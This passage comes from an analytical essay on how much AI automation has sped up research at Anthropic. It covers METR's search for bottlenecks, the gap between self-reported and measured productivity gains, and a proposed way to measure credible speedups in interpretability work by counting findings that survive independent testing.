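If slow human stages limit the gains from automation, progress at Anthropic should level off unless AI takes over those stages too. METR looked for limits on further progress over the next 12 months, including in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them. It warns of a significant risk that the acceleration will increase.

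This is serious evidence against the Amdahl argument as a forecast for AI companies. People at Anthropic still direct most of the research, and the company had described human review of code as a bottleneck, but its overall pace roughly doubled. METR's list doesn't include human checking, but a severe shortage of it would presumably slow algorithmic progress, and METR didn't find a limit there. The premise that stages without a tool stay at human speed looks especially weak. METR sees signs that fully autonomous research will soon contribute more, and each task that AI takes over raises the limit on the overall speedup.

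The finding doesn't contradict the formula. In the 100-hour example, keeping hypothesis choice and verification at the old speed still allows a speedup of up to 2.9. A company with the same division of time could double its pace and stay well below that limit. If its pace rose well above 3 while people did those two stages as slowly as before, strict Amdahl's law would be wrong for that kind of work.

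METR also has doubts about its own finding. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. It isn't confident in its current view and may have missed important bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them.

The finding also doesn't transfer easily to interpretability. The AECI measures capabilities on well-specified tasks, and a researcher who changes a training method can see within hours or days whether the scores went up. No equally trustworthy score shows whether a researcher was right to label a feature "recorded evidence". Anthropic could therefore double the pace of its capabilities research without learning any faster which explanations of its models are true.

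Faster progress could even increase the amount of checking needed, because new models can make an evaluator's validation out of date. The lab with 40 agent-written studies a week would fall behind if it had to repeat the validation more than about once every six weeks.

### Errors in people's own estimates

Infobae reports that METR considered the 12-fold estimates very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and because a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain in the company's speed. In an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, and criticized its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions.

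This caution comes partly from METR's own early-2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. AI increased the time they took by 19%, but the developers had expected a 24% reduction and afterwards believed there had been a 20% reduction. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

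The developers in the trial used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so as a measurement of AI it is now mostly of historical interest, but it still shows how far people can misjudge their own speed. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were off by the same factor, their multiplier of 12 would become 8, still about four times the company's measured speedup. An error of that size can't explain the gap by itself, though people may make larger errors when AI does most of the work and they no longer remember how long it used to take.

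In METR's 2026 survey of speed and value uplift, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. When asked the same question about three dates, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiplier of 2.5 in March 2027.

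The survey could show that people distinguish speed from value and that their answers are mostly consistent. METR found anomalies serious enough to remove in only 3% of responses. But the survey didn't time anyone's work, so it could not show that the answers are right. Respondents estimated a 30% gain for March 2025, while the trial from the same months found a slowdown. Both results could be correct, since the two groups did different work, but respondents may also have consistently overestimated their gains.

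A new randomized trial would avoid the problem of self-reports but could miss some of the largest gains. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to take part if they have to do some tasks without it, or may leave out the tasks where they need it most. Giving a new tool to different teams in different months would partly avoid this, because nobody would have to give up a tool they already use.

### A credible multiplier for interpretability

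None of these figures is for interpretability. To calculate a credible one, a team would first have to record the human hours spent on each stage before and after automation, including time spent writing instructions for agents and redoing failed work. It would report added checking separately, since people skip that first when they are in a hurry. It would also report computing costs and elapsed time separately.

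The team would also have to count the right output. Labels, experiments and papers are easy to count, but a team can produce more of them without learning anything more. A better measure is the number of findings that survive independent testing, divided by all the human hours spent on the project. Someone outside the team could test a feature label by trying it on new passages, or a causal claim by repeating the ablation on new prompts. The testers shouldn't know whether a finding comes from before or after automation.

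The next table uses the 100-hour project again, with invented numbers of findings. Both automated versions make labeling 100 times faster and coding five times faster. In the last column, the team spends ten more hours on checking and corrects one wrong finding before publication.

| | Before automation | With both tools | With both tools and more checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 100 | 51.25 | 61.25 |
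| Findings reported | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Findings that survive independent testing | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Surviving findings per 100 hours | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

With both tools, the team could truthfully claim to label features 100 times as fast or to finish projects 1.95 times as fast, but it produces only 1.3 times as many surviving findings per hour. Adding ten hours of checking slows the project but raises that last multiplier from 1.3 to 1.6, so a team that reports only its speed has an incentive to skip work that makes it more productive.

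One project is far too small a sample for such a claim. Suppose the team tests 40 findings from each period, and 75% of the old ones and 50% of the new ones survive. Even if the team measured its hours perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier of 1.3 runs from about 0.9 to 1.9, so it can't be sure it has gained anything. Testing 160 findings from each period would narrow the interval to 1.1 to 1.6. At 2.2 hours per test, that would take about 700 hours, so several labs might have to share the work.

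Counting surviving findings still gives a trivial result the same weight as an important one. A team could raise its multiplier by asking easier questions, much as some scientists say AI encourages them to choose safer projects. To check for this, outside researchers could rate the importance of each finding without knowing which period it came from. Their ratings would be subjective and would often differ, but the team would at least notice if its findings had become more numerous but less interesting.
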